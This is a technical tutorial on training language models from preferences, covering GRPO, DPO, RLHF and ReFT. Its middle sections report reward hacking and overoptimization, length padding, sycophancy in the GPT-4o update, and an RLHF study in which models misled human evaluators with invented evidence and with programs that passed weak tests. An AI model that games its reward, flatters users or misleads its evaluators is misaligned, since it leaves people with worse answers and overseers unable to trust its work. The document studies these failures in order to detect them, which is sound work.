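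A learned reward model rarely gives exact ties, but GRPO can turn nearly tied scores into large advantages. Scores of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, about as large as in the first example. If the differences of 0.01 are noise, GRPO amplifies that noise. Lanchantin and colleagues only subtracted the mean, which would leave the nonzero advantages at 0.01 and −0.01. A variant called Dr. GRPO does the same.

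Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. Under GRPO, a prompt that the policy solves once in 16 attempts has about half the weight of one it solves eight times. Without the division, it would have about a quarter of the weight. Heckel and colleagues tested rules that give hard prompts more weight than GRPO does. On number puzzles, a 3-billion-parameter base model that initially solved 2.5% reached about 80% with two of these rules and 74% with GRPO. The rules made no notable difference for models that already solved 30% to 40% of their training problems.

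GRPO normally keeps PPO's clipped ratio, which restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can gain only 0.2 percentage points before clipping stops the update from raising it further, while one at 80% can gain 16. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests DPPO, which limits the change in the probabilities (their total variation) instead of the ratio. In RLHF runs on two open models, DPPO raised the learned reward faster than GRPO and to a higher level. This shows better optimisation but not necessarily better responses, since the score from the reward model used in training can keep rising after the responses stop improving.

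### Deriving DPO from the same optimum

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model as well. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for the optimal policy and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is still impossible to compute, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels. Replacing the optimal policy with the one in training gives a loss for each comparison:

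loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))])

Here y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. The loss is the reward-model loss from the previous section, with β · log(π / π_ref) in place of the score. Training adjusts the language model's own weights until its probabilities, relative to the reference model's, fit the labels.

The policy starts out equal to the reference model, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one. The bracket becomes log 4, or 1.39. At β = 0.1, this gives the preferred response a 53% chance of winning the comparison, and the loss falls only to 0.63. To match labellers who choose the preferred response 73% of the time, the policy would have to change the odds between the two responses by a factor of 22,000, as in the earlier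 example.

As in reward-model training, a comparison moves the weights more when the implied score is higher for the rejected response. Rafailov and colleagues found that raising the probability of preferred responses and lowering that of rejected ones without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

The DPO loss measures change relative to the reference model, so a low value doesn't mean that the policy favours the better response. If the reference model produces the rejected response 1,000 times as often as the preferred one and training cuts this to 10 times, the loss at β = 0.5 falls from 0.69 to under 0.10, even though the policy still favours the rejected response. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse such cases in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* and conclude that the two methods are equivalent only when the reference model is good enough.

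Their account of the failure is useful, but "equivalent" needs qualifying. In this example, with a true reward gap of one point, RLHF's optimum would still favour the worse response by 135 to 1. DPO has the same optimum if the data contain the exact share of people who prefer each response. Real datasets often have just one label per pair, and then nothing in the loss stops training at that optimum. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO's implied rewards grew without limit and even preferred responses ended up with near-zero probability. This can happen because the loss keeps falling as long as the rejected response loses probability faster than the preferred one.

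### Fixed comparisons or new responses

DPO is much simpler to run than PPO. It needs only the policy and the reference model and samples nothing during training, so it resembles SFT on pairs of responses. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat PPO on summarisation and single-turn dialogue in the original experiments, which used models of up to six billion parameters.

Its weakness is that the comparisons come from an earlier model or a different one. As training changes the policy, it starts to produce responses unlike any in the data, and their faults go uncorrected. PPO and GRPO instead score the policy's current responses. If a good response has a probability of 0.1%, 1,000 samples from the starting model will contain about one example of it. Once training has raised the probability to 10%, the next 1,000 samples will contain about 100. *Coverage Improvement and Fast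 Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, learning only from the starting model's samples can need vastly more data than learning from samples from the current policy.

DPO's loss also works with responses generated during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO, in which the current policy writes several responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair for the next update. Unlike standard DPO, this method needs a reward model, but it still doesn't need a value model.

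Lanchantin and colleagues separated the effect of the loss from the effect of new responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 real user prompts, using the same open reward model for every method. Offline DPO took all its responses from the starting model, while online DPO and GRPO took them from the latest weights. A semi-online version took them from a copy of the model that was updated only every few steps. They also trained separate models on maths problems, with a correctness check as the reward. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard in the table are chat benchmarks, judged here by GPT-4o, and AlpacaEval's win rate is corrected for length.

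| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Math500 (separate models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 38.3 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 59.4 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO | 60.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 55.0 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Training on new responses made more difference than the choice between DPO and GRPO. Online DPO scored higher than GRPO on AlpacaEval and lower on Arena-Hard, but both clearly beat offline DPO. Semi-online DPO came close to online DPO on most measures, and it can be more efficient because many machines can generate responses in parallel while training continues. With semi-online DPO, updating every 100 steps worked well for maths but was too unstable for chat.

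The results come from one small model, and language models judged the chat responses. The responses also grew longer during the online chat runs because the reward model favoured length, so Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints using a length-adjusted reward. Their DPO runs often diverged suddenly, despite the simpler loss.

Earlier comparisons of PPO with offline DPO were less clear. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reviews one study in which carefully tuned PPO performed better and another in which DPO could match it given high-quality data. In the second study, better preference data improved results by 8%, and switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5%. The review recommends PPO when the data cover too few kinds of response and the developers can afford four to eight times the training cost. For most other users, it recommends SimPO, a method similar to DPO that needs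 no reference model and adjusts for response length.

Offline training makes most sense when each rollout is expensive, as it is for research agents. To train such agents, *OffSeeker* (2026) had the SFT model attempt each task several times, paired the two best attempts with the two worst, and ran DPO on about 21,000 pairs. As another compromise, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) has the current model write one batch of responses before training and mixes the resulting pairs with older data. For ordinary chat, where responses are cheap to sample and a decent reward model is available, the evidence favours generating new responses during training.

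### The RLHF stage of Rufus-Air

Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe, from September 2026, describes its final RLHF stage in unusual detail. Before that stage, the model had been through SFT and six rounds of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use. Chang and colleagues added RLHF because the final answers had grown longer without becoming more useful, and because no earlier stage had included an explicit check for harmful or incoherent content in them. They chose online training over DPO so that the reward would apply to the policy's own outputs.

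The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model from the same series as the top model in the previous section's RewardBench 2 table. For prompts, the team considered three public datasets of human comparisons. It removed examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate responses, then scored the rest with the reward model.

| Dataset | Examples before filtering | Examples after filtering | Mean score, preferred | Mean score, rejected |
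|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 84,402 | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 |
| HelpSteer3 | 38,459 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 |
| HH-RLHF | 112,052 | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 |

The scores have no common zero point, so only the gap within each row is informative. Even a wide gap doesn't guarantee that the reward model will score new responses well. HelpSteer3 has the widest gap, but in a trial run with its prompts, the reward rose slowly while the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and at following instructions. The reward model could evidently rank the dataset's own responses but couldn't reliably score the policy's new ones. Prompts for tool use or with complicated instructions were also unsuitable, because the reward model couldn't reliably determine whether a response met all the requirements.

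Chang and colleagues settled on HH-RLHF, a set of mostly short conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on the whole set noticeably damaged other abilities, especially coding and instruction following. They attributed this to the invalid examples and trained the final model on the 75,815 examples that passed the filter. They filtered based on the dataset's responses, which the RLHF stage never used, so the filter tested the prompts only indirectly. They give no figures for the damage, so it is hard to judge how much of it the filter prevented.

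To keep answers short, the team lowered the scores of overlong responses in proportion to their excess length, but only if the score was positive. This exception makes sense if the penalty shrinks the score toward zero, since shrinking a score of −4 would make a bad response look better. It also means that a long response with a negative score gets no penalty for its length.

The team updated the policy with GRPO. In each round, the policy wrote five responses to each of 768 prompts, and the team updated the weights twice using those 3,840 responses. They released the checkpoint from iteration 29. If an iteration is one such round, the stage used about 22,000 prompts, less than a third of those available. The policy ran on eight machines with eight H200 GPUs each, and the reward model ran on a ninth machine.

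Alongside the Arena-Hard gains given in the previous section, scores on the other benchmarks that the team monitored moved by at most 1.3 points. A precise-instruction test rose from 80.0% to 80.7%, and one of two maths competitions fell from 85.0% to 83.75%. During training, the team also tracked the reward model's scores on Arena-Hard prompts, which makes Arena-Hard a less independent test of the gains. If those scores influenced the choice of checkpoint, the final win rates are somewhat inflated.

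Lanchantin and colleagues measured the kind of damage that Rufus-Air's filter was meant to prevent. When they trained their 8-billion-parameter model on chat prompts alone, its Math500 accuracy fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. When they trained it on both chat prompts and maths problems, rewarding the maths answers with a correctness check, its accuracy was 57.3%. Its Arena-Hard score was also higher, at 57.1 compared with 50.4 after chat training alone.

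## How RLHF goes wrong and how to detect it

A reward model learns from responses that earlier models wrote, but in RLHF it scores responses from a policy that keeps changing. The policy can get a higher score by writing better responses or by writing responses that the reward model overrates. The second is called reward hacking. If it goes far enough, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse, which is called overoptimization.

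### Overoptimization

Measuring overoptimization with human judges would take a great many judgements at every stage of training, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model in their place. This "gold" model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and its score was treated as true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90% of them to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO with no KL penalty. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

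This formula fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model, R is the gain in gold score, and a and b depend on the reward model. The slope of R is a − b − b log d, so R peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). For the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.3, this is d ≈ 10.3.

| d | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
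| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 786 | 0 |

Stopping at about a quarter of the KL divergence where the gain peaks still gives 84% of the best possible gain. Training too long is much worse than stopping early, since by d = 28 the policy is no better than when it started.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mostly to responses that differ from the reward model's training data, where the link between score and quality weakens. Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall on their own. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point better in true quality, and the other point is noise. Choosing higher-scoring responses therefore improves average quality less than expected, but never lowers it.

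Larger reward models had a lower b and nearly the same a. In the example, lowering b from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak to d = 20 and raises the gain at the peak from 3.1 to 5.0. Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy.

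The KL penalty in the RLHF objective slowed the policy's movement away from the starting model, but it did not change the gold score at any given divergence from that model. Its effect was similar to stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Later work found similar curves with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 to measure quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that the decline can begin during the first pass through the data. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from a rubric, a list of separately scored criteria. In a medical run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.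 In a science run, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

Some imperfect reward models don't produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks responses perfectly, so picking the highest-scoring response does no harm. The damage depends on whether training favours the responses that the proxy overrates.

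### How much data a reward model needs

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Good responses can be identified only among those the comparisons cover, and the best of M random draws from a bell curve improves only as √log M. Increasing the KL budget helps until it reaches about log M, and each doubling of the data raises that limit by only about 0.7.

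They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy don't distinguish it from √log M. If the gain is proportional to √log M, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by about 40%.

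The budget doesn't apply directly to a PPO run, because Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and never trained a policy. Gao and colleagues showed that PPO moves much further from the starting model for the same improvement. A KL divergence of 12 can therefore correspond to quite different amounts of improvement in the two settings. Neither team collected new human labels for its experiment. The results support collecting more comparisons before training longer, but developers still have to find the peak of each run by testing it.

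### New comparisons during training

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that each new reward model has the same a and b and that the distances d from successive rounds add up. In the example, one round to d = 10.3 gains 3.1, while two rounds of half that distance gain 2.6 each, or 5.2 in total. The formula can't hold for very short rounds, because it would predict unlimited gains as the number of rounds increases.

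New labels cost money, so *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reuses existing ones. It retrains the reward model several times during RLHF, each time giving more weight to comparisons between responses that the current policy is likely to produce. This led to a higher final reward than standard PPO, which stagnated. The method can't help with responses unlike anything in the original comparisons, because reweighting adds no information about them.

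### Length and style

People often prefer longer answers because they often contain more information. A reward model trained on those choices may learn to reward the information, the length, or both, and ordinary comparisons do little to separate the two. If it rewards length, the policy may learn to pad its answers, since padding is easier to produce than information. Gao and colleagues saw policies in the InstructGPT setting write very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

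Suppose a reward model scores answers 0.5 points too high for every 100 tokens. Adding 200 tokens of padding then raises an answer's score by one point. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the padded answer over the concise one by about 22,000, just as it would for a real one-point improvement in quality. A bias that barely affects accuracy on held-out comparisons can therefore change most of the policy's answers.

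Other features can have the same effect. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Lambert mentions answers that sound confident but are no more helpful, and rare tokens that happen to trigger high scores.

Average response length is easy to log, and a steady rise alongside the reward is a reason to check some responses for padding. The rise doesn't prove padding, since harder prompts may need longer answers. A more direct test is to add sentences that contribute nothing to a response and see whether the reward model raises its score. Stiennon and colleagues used the edited summaries described earlier to test the opposite case, where the shorter version was better.

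The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for length, but a single rate is hard to get right. If the reward model gives 0.8 undeserved points per 100 tokens on essays and 0.2 on factual questions, a penalty of 0.5 per 100 tokens still rewards padded essays and makes factual answers too short. Rufus-Air's penalty partly avoided this problem by applying only to overlong responses.

Length penalties also don't fix other errors. In the DPO experiments above, correcting for length changed the win rate at a given KL divergence but did not stop overoptimization, and may have made it worse. Smaller models and models kept closer to the reference model relied more on length, so a strict KL limit doesn't guarantee concise answers.

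### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or flatter the user rather than give accurate answers or good advice. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, that made the problem obvious to ordinary users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

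The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes had weakened the influence of the primary reward signal. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the click-based reward gives them 0.3 and 0.8. If clicks make up 20% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.86 to 0.48. If their share rises to 60% while both rewards stay the same, the flattering answer wins by 0.64 to 0.58.

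OpenAI's pre-release tests missed the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that testers' instructions focused on tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. Some testers said the model seemed slightly "off", but the company went ahead because of positive results from A/B tests, which compared versions on real users. Those tests were a poor check for sycophancy because they relied on users' immediate reactions, which the new reward had also trained the model to improve. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

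### Whether preference data cause sycophancy

The GPT-4o case involved clicks from users, whereas most RLHF data come from paid labellers who compare responses. The evidence that labellers' preferences cause sycophancy is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues, who found that people in the HH-RLHF dataset tended to prefer responses that matched their beliefs. It also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more social sycophancy in preferred responses across four datasets. Its own study of three datasets found that preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

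An effect can be large on particular prompts even when the average difference is small. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) took prompts that pushed toward a wrong answer, sampled 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

RLHF can make a model agree with mistaken users more often, even when the reward model favours correcting them on most prompts and on average. For example, suppose the reference model agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time, and the reward model favours agreement by 0.3 points on 35% of prompts and correction by 0.3 points on the other 65%. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy agrees 83% of the time on the first group and 1% on the second, which raises the overall rate of agreement from 20% to 30%.

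*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) argues that preference training plays a secondary role in sycophancy, and that many papers have repeated the claim that it is the main cause without testing it. The two views are compatible if models already agree too readily after SFT, and RLHF makes this worse on some prompts. Developers can check their own model by running the same sycophancy test on the checkpoints from before and after RLHF.

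A simple way to test for sycophancy is to ask the model each factual question three times, once with no opinion from the user, once with a wrong opinion and once with a correct one. If accuracy is 90% with no opinion and 70% with a wrong one, the 20-point drop measures sycophancy. The version with a correct opinion shows whether the model has learned to disagree with everyone, which penalising all agreement during training would encourage. The test is harder to apply to personal advice, where there may be no agreed correct answer, and much of the GPT-4o update's bad behaviour involved such advice.

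### Misled evaluators

Gao and colleagues treated the gold model's judgement as the truth, so their experiment couldn't detect errors in human judgement. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied such errors with 35 readers and 10 programmers. The readers had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. The programmers had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Both tasks had reliable correct answers, against which the participants' judgements could be compared.

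The team trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on general chat preferences and the other on people's judgements of similar answers. For programming, a solution earned the reward if it passed the problem's two simplest tests. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that people judged correct, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

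| Task and reward | Change in approval | False positive rate before RLHF | False positive rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly improved. After RLHF, the reading models gave more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence for wrong answers. The wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. The programmers spent slightly longer on these outputs, an average of 558 seconds instead of 540, so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

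The reading results have a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the passages off after a few hundred tokens. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text. The reward models were not given the passage at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it.

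Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model but did not repeat the human study. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they truncated the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, it did not fall as the reward rose, so truncation alone doesn't explain the original reward hacking.

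A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that truncation is common in RL software and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long source. Real labellers work under such limits, but in this study the evaluators had the passage and the reward model didn't. A policy that can't see the answer can learn little except how to sound convincing.

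The reading results are therefore evidence about RLHF when neither the policy nor the reward model has the information it needs, and a poor guide to how often standard RLHF misleads people. The programming result is somewhat stronger, although the code also truncated about a third of the programming prompts and limited solutions to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues think it unlikely that these limits explain most of the effect. The two-test reward was deliberately a weak check, and training against weak graders can cause similar problems even without human preferences.

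All three runs would have looked successful if judged by approval alone. Developers can catch this failure by including questions with known answers in human evaluations and tracking how often evaluators accept wrong answers. Giving evaluators the source, more time or better tools should reduce their errors, but it makes each judgement more expensive and may still not be enough for work that experts find hard to check.

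### Loss of diversity and other abilities

RLHF can also make responses less varied, even when the reward model ranks them sensibly. In the earlier example from RewardBench 2, a reward model scored red 2.0, green 1.8 and brown 0.5 as colours of the rainbow. If the reference model gives each answer a probability of one third, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 gives red 58% and green 39%. At β = 0.1, it gives red 88% and green 12%. The lower β all but eliminates brown, which is wrong, but it also removes most of the variety among the right answers.

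Chandna and colleagues saw an extreme case when they reproduced the original reading experiment. The SFT model already chose answer B on 88.5% of the questions. After PPO, the models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. This is one faulty set-up with only two possible answers, so it is weak evidence of how much variety a chat model loses. To measure that, developers can sample perhaps 20 responses to each of a fixed set of prompts and count how many differ in substance. A larger β or an earlier checkpoint preserves more variety but gives somewhat less reward.

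Training on preferences can also damage abilities that the reward doesn't cover. Lanchantin and colleagues' model lost some of its maths skills after training on chat prompts alone, but mixing in maths problems prevented the loss. Ouyang and colleagues had earlier reduced a similar problem in InstructGPT by mixing next-token training on pre-training text into the PPO updates. Both remedies protect mainly the abilities that the added data cover, so developers still need to test others separately.

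### Monitoring a run

In the typical failing run, according to Lambert, training reward keeps climbing after other evaluations have peaked, so the run looks healthy. Developers should therefore compare the reward with measurements that training doesn't directly optimise. Before the run, they can set aside prompts that neither the reward model nor the policy will train on. At regular checkpoints, they sample responses to these prompts and record the proxy reward, the KL divergence from the reference model and the average length. People then compare each response with the SFT model's response to the same prompt. They see the two in random order and aren't told which model wrote which.

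The readings might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Checkpoint | Proxy reward | KL divergence | Average tokens | Human win rate against SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0 | 0 | 210 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 8 | 225 | 61% |
| 200 | 1.5 | 20 | 260 | 64% |
| 300 | 2.1 | 41 | 340 | 59% |

Between checkpoints 200 and 300, the reward rises by 0.6 and the responses grow by 80 tokens, but the win rate falls by five points. Someone should read the longer responses before training continues. With 400 independent comparisons per checkpoint, the fall is only about 1.5 standard errors and could be chance. With 1,000, it is about 2.3 standard errors, which is a reasonable basis for going back to checkpoint 200.

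The team needs new judgements at each checkpoint, because old labels describe responses the policy may no longer write. Some items should have known answers, so the team can see whether people are approving more mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. After choosing a checkpoint, the team should evaluate it on another set of unused prompts, since the highest of several noisy win rates is probably an overestimate.

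## The ReFT procedure and its results

RLHF can go wrong because its reward is only a prediction of what people would prefer. ReFT avoids that error on problems with known answers by having a short program compare the model's answer with the correct one. The program doesn't check the reasoning behind the answer, which causes the method's most serious failure. Luong and colleagues tested ReFT on three sets of maths problems in their paper, *ReFT*, published in the proceedings of the ACL computational linguistics conference in August 2024.

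### The SFT warm-up

ReFT needs questions, each with a worked solution and a final answer. In the warm-up, the model learns to reproduce the worked solutions through ordinary SFT. Luong and colleagues usually ran this stage for two epochs (passes through the training set). The warm-up helps the model produce some correct answers, which the later reinforcement learning can reward, and teaches it to present its answer in a form that a program can extract.

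The worked solutions came in two forms. A natural-language CoT explains the steps in words and ends with a sentence such as "The answer is 10." A program CoT is a short Python function that a computer runs to get the answer, so the model has to set up the calculation but doesn't have to do the arithmetic. For the Weng problem, the function sets the hourly rate to 12 and the minutes to 50, divides the minutes by 60, multiplies by the rate and returns the result.

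GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote both kinds of solution after seeing a few examples. ReFT uses the same training questions as SFT and no extra annotations, as Luong and colleagues stress, but both methods relied on this stronger commercial model for those solutions.

### One round of reinforcement learning

After the warm-up, training uses only the questions and their final answers. Each round has five steps:

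1. Draw a batch of questions (32 in the main experiments).
2. Sample a new solution to each question from the current policy.
3. Extract the final answer from the text, or run the program to get it.
4. Compare it with the correct answer and assign a reward.
5. Compute the advantage of every token and update the weights twice with PPO.

The reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong number and 0 if there is no answer to extract. On the Weng problem, a solution that ends in 10 gets 1, one that ends in 600 gets 0.1, and one that breaks off halfway gets 0. The 0.1 applies only to datasets where every answer is a number, so a wrong letter on a multiple-choice question gets 0.

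The partial reward gives the model something to learn from while correct answers are still rare. Suppose the model solves a problem 2% of the time and otherwise always ends with a wrong number. Its average reward is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.1, or 0.118, and most of that comes from wrong answers. The model learns to finish its solutions, but it also learns that giving any number earns more reward than saying it can't solve the problem, which is the opposite of what someone who prefers "I don't know" to a wrong number would want.

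The total reward also includes the usual KL penalty, with a coefficient β of 0.01 for programs and 0.05 for natural language. During a GSM8K run with programs, the divergence was high at first and then stayed between 0 and 10. If those figures are totals for a whole solution, the later penalty was at most 0.1, a tenth of the reward for a correct answer.

The value model shares the policy's weights and adds a single layer on top, which starts with random values. Accuracy fell just after the warm-up and didn't start to recover until about epoch 8. Luong and colleagues attribute this to the new layer. They tried several warm-up lengths, and none had an obvious advantage.

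### Advantages in a four-token response

A response of four tokens is enough to show how one reward at the end affects every token. Suppose the value model predicts 0.6 before each token and there is no KL penalty. The published settings are a discount factor γ of 0.95 and λ = 1. For each of the first three tokens, the error term is

δ = 0 + 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.03

If the answer is correct, the last token's error term δ is 1 − 0.6 = 0.40, which is also its advantage. Each earlier token's advantage is its own δ plus 0.95 times the next token's advantage, so the third token's advantage is −0.03 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.35.

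| Outcome | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Wrong number | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.50 |
| No answer | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

PPO therefore makes every token of the correct response more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. If a model sets up a problem correctly but makes a mistake in the last line, the correct steps become less likely along with the mistake. A good value model could limit this by predicting a higher reward after a correct step, but the constant prediction of 0.6 in this example can't.

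The discount has a much larger effect on long solutions. A reward of 1 shrinks to 0.95^100, or 0.006, at a token 100 places before the end, so the opening steps would get almost no credit. However, Luong and colleagues may have swapped γ and λ. They describe λ as the discount for rewards, but γ has that role in the standard formula given in RLHF Book's *Lecture 4*. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the correct response's advantages would be 0.34, 0.36, 0.38 and 0.40, and the reward itself wouldn't shrink with distance.

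### Data, compute and baselines

Luong and colleagues used three datasets in their experiments. GSM8K has about 7,400 training questions and 1,319 test questions. SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic word problems, has about 3,000 and 1,000. MathQA, which is multiple choice, has about 15,000 and 1,605. They trained two base models: CodeLLAMA-7B, which specialises in code, and Galactica-6.7B, which specialises in science.

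The reinforcement learning ran for 300 epochs on eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. The algorithm implies one sample per question per epoch, so a GSM8K run with solutions written as programs would have produced about 2.2 million of them. The paper gives no training times but lists slow training as a limitation. A higher learning rate might speed up training but could make the policy unstable.

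They compared ReFT with three baselines:

- **SFT** ran for 40 epochs, and they kept the best checkpoint.
- **Offline self-training** sampled 100 solutions per question from the warm-up checkpoint, kept up to ten different correct ones, and ran SFT on these together with the original solutions. It is close to the rejection-sampling fine-tuning of Yuan and colleagues.
- **Online self-training** began with the same warm-up as ReFT and sampled new solutions throughout training. It kept the correct ones and imitated them alongside the original solutions. It had no KL penalty and learned nothing from wrong answers.

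### Accuracy on the three datasets

The table gives accuracy in percent, with one sampled or computed answer per question. "Words" means natural-language CoT.

| Model and training | GSM8K, words | GSM8K, program | SVAMP, words | SVAMP, program | MathQA, words | MathQA, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLLAMA, SFT | 43.59 | 63.68 | 58.09 | 75.40 | 56.01 | 64.79 |
| CodeLLAMA, offline self-training | 45.10 | 68.00 | 60.20 | 77.69 | 59.81 | 68.53 |
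| CodeLLAMA, online self-training | 44.66 | 67.85 | 58.60 | 77.40 | 56.95 | 68.85 |
| CodeLLAMA, ReFT | 53.30 | 75.28 | 64.50 | 79.19 | 60.13 | 71.83 |
| Galactica, SFT | 42.68 | 58.83 | 54.50 | 70.09 | 58.07 | 64.61 |
| Galactica, offline self-training | 42.60 | 60.72 | 57.90 | 72.30 | 60.75 | 67.04 |
| Galactica, online self-training | 47.84 | 62.93 | 59.40 | 74.59 | 59.38 | 61.24 |
| Galactica, ReFT | 48.14 | 68.91 | 61.40 | 74.09 | 58.13 | 70.47 |

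When solutions were written as programs, ReFT raised CodeLLAMA's GSM8K accuracy from 63.68% to 75.28%, which is 153 more correct answers out of 1,319 questions. That is far more than chance would explain. Nearly all of the gain came from reinforcement learning. According to the model card for *ReFT*, the checkpoint scored 63.00% after two epochs of warm-up. Further SFT added less than one percentage point to that score, while reinforcement learning added more than 12.

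In one GSM8K problem, Sam and Harry have 100 feet of fence, Harry gets 60 feet more than Sam, and the task is to find Sam's share. After five epochs, the SFT model gave Harry half the fence plus 60 feet and Sam the other half, then subtracted both amounts from 100 to get −60. The ReFT model subtracted 60 from 100 and halved the rest to get the correct answer, 20 feet.

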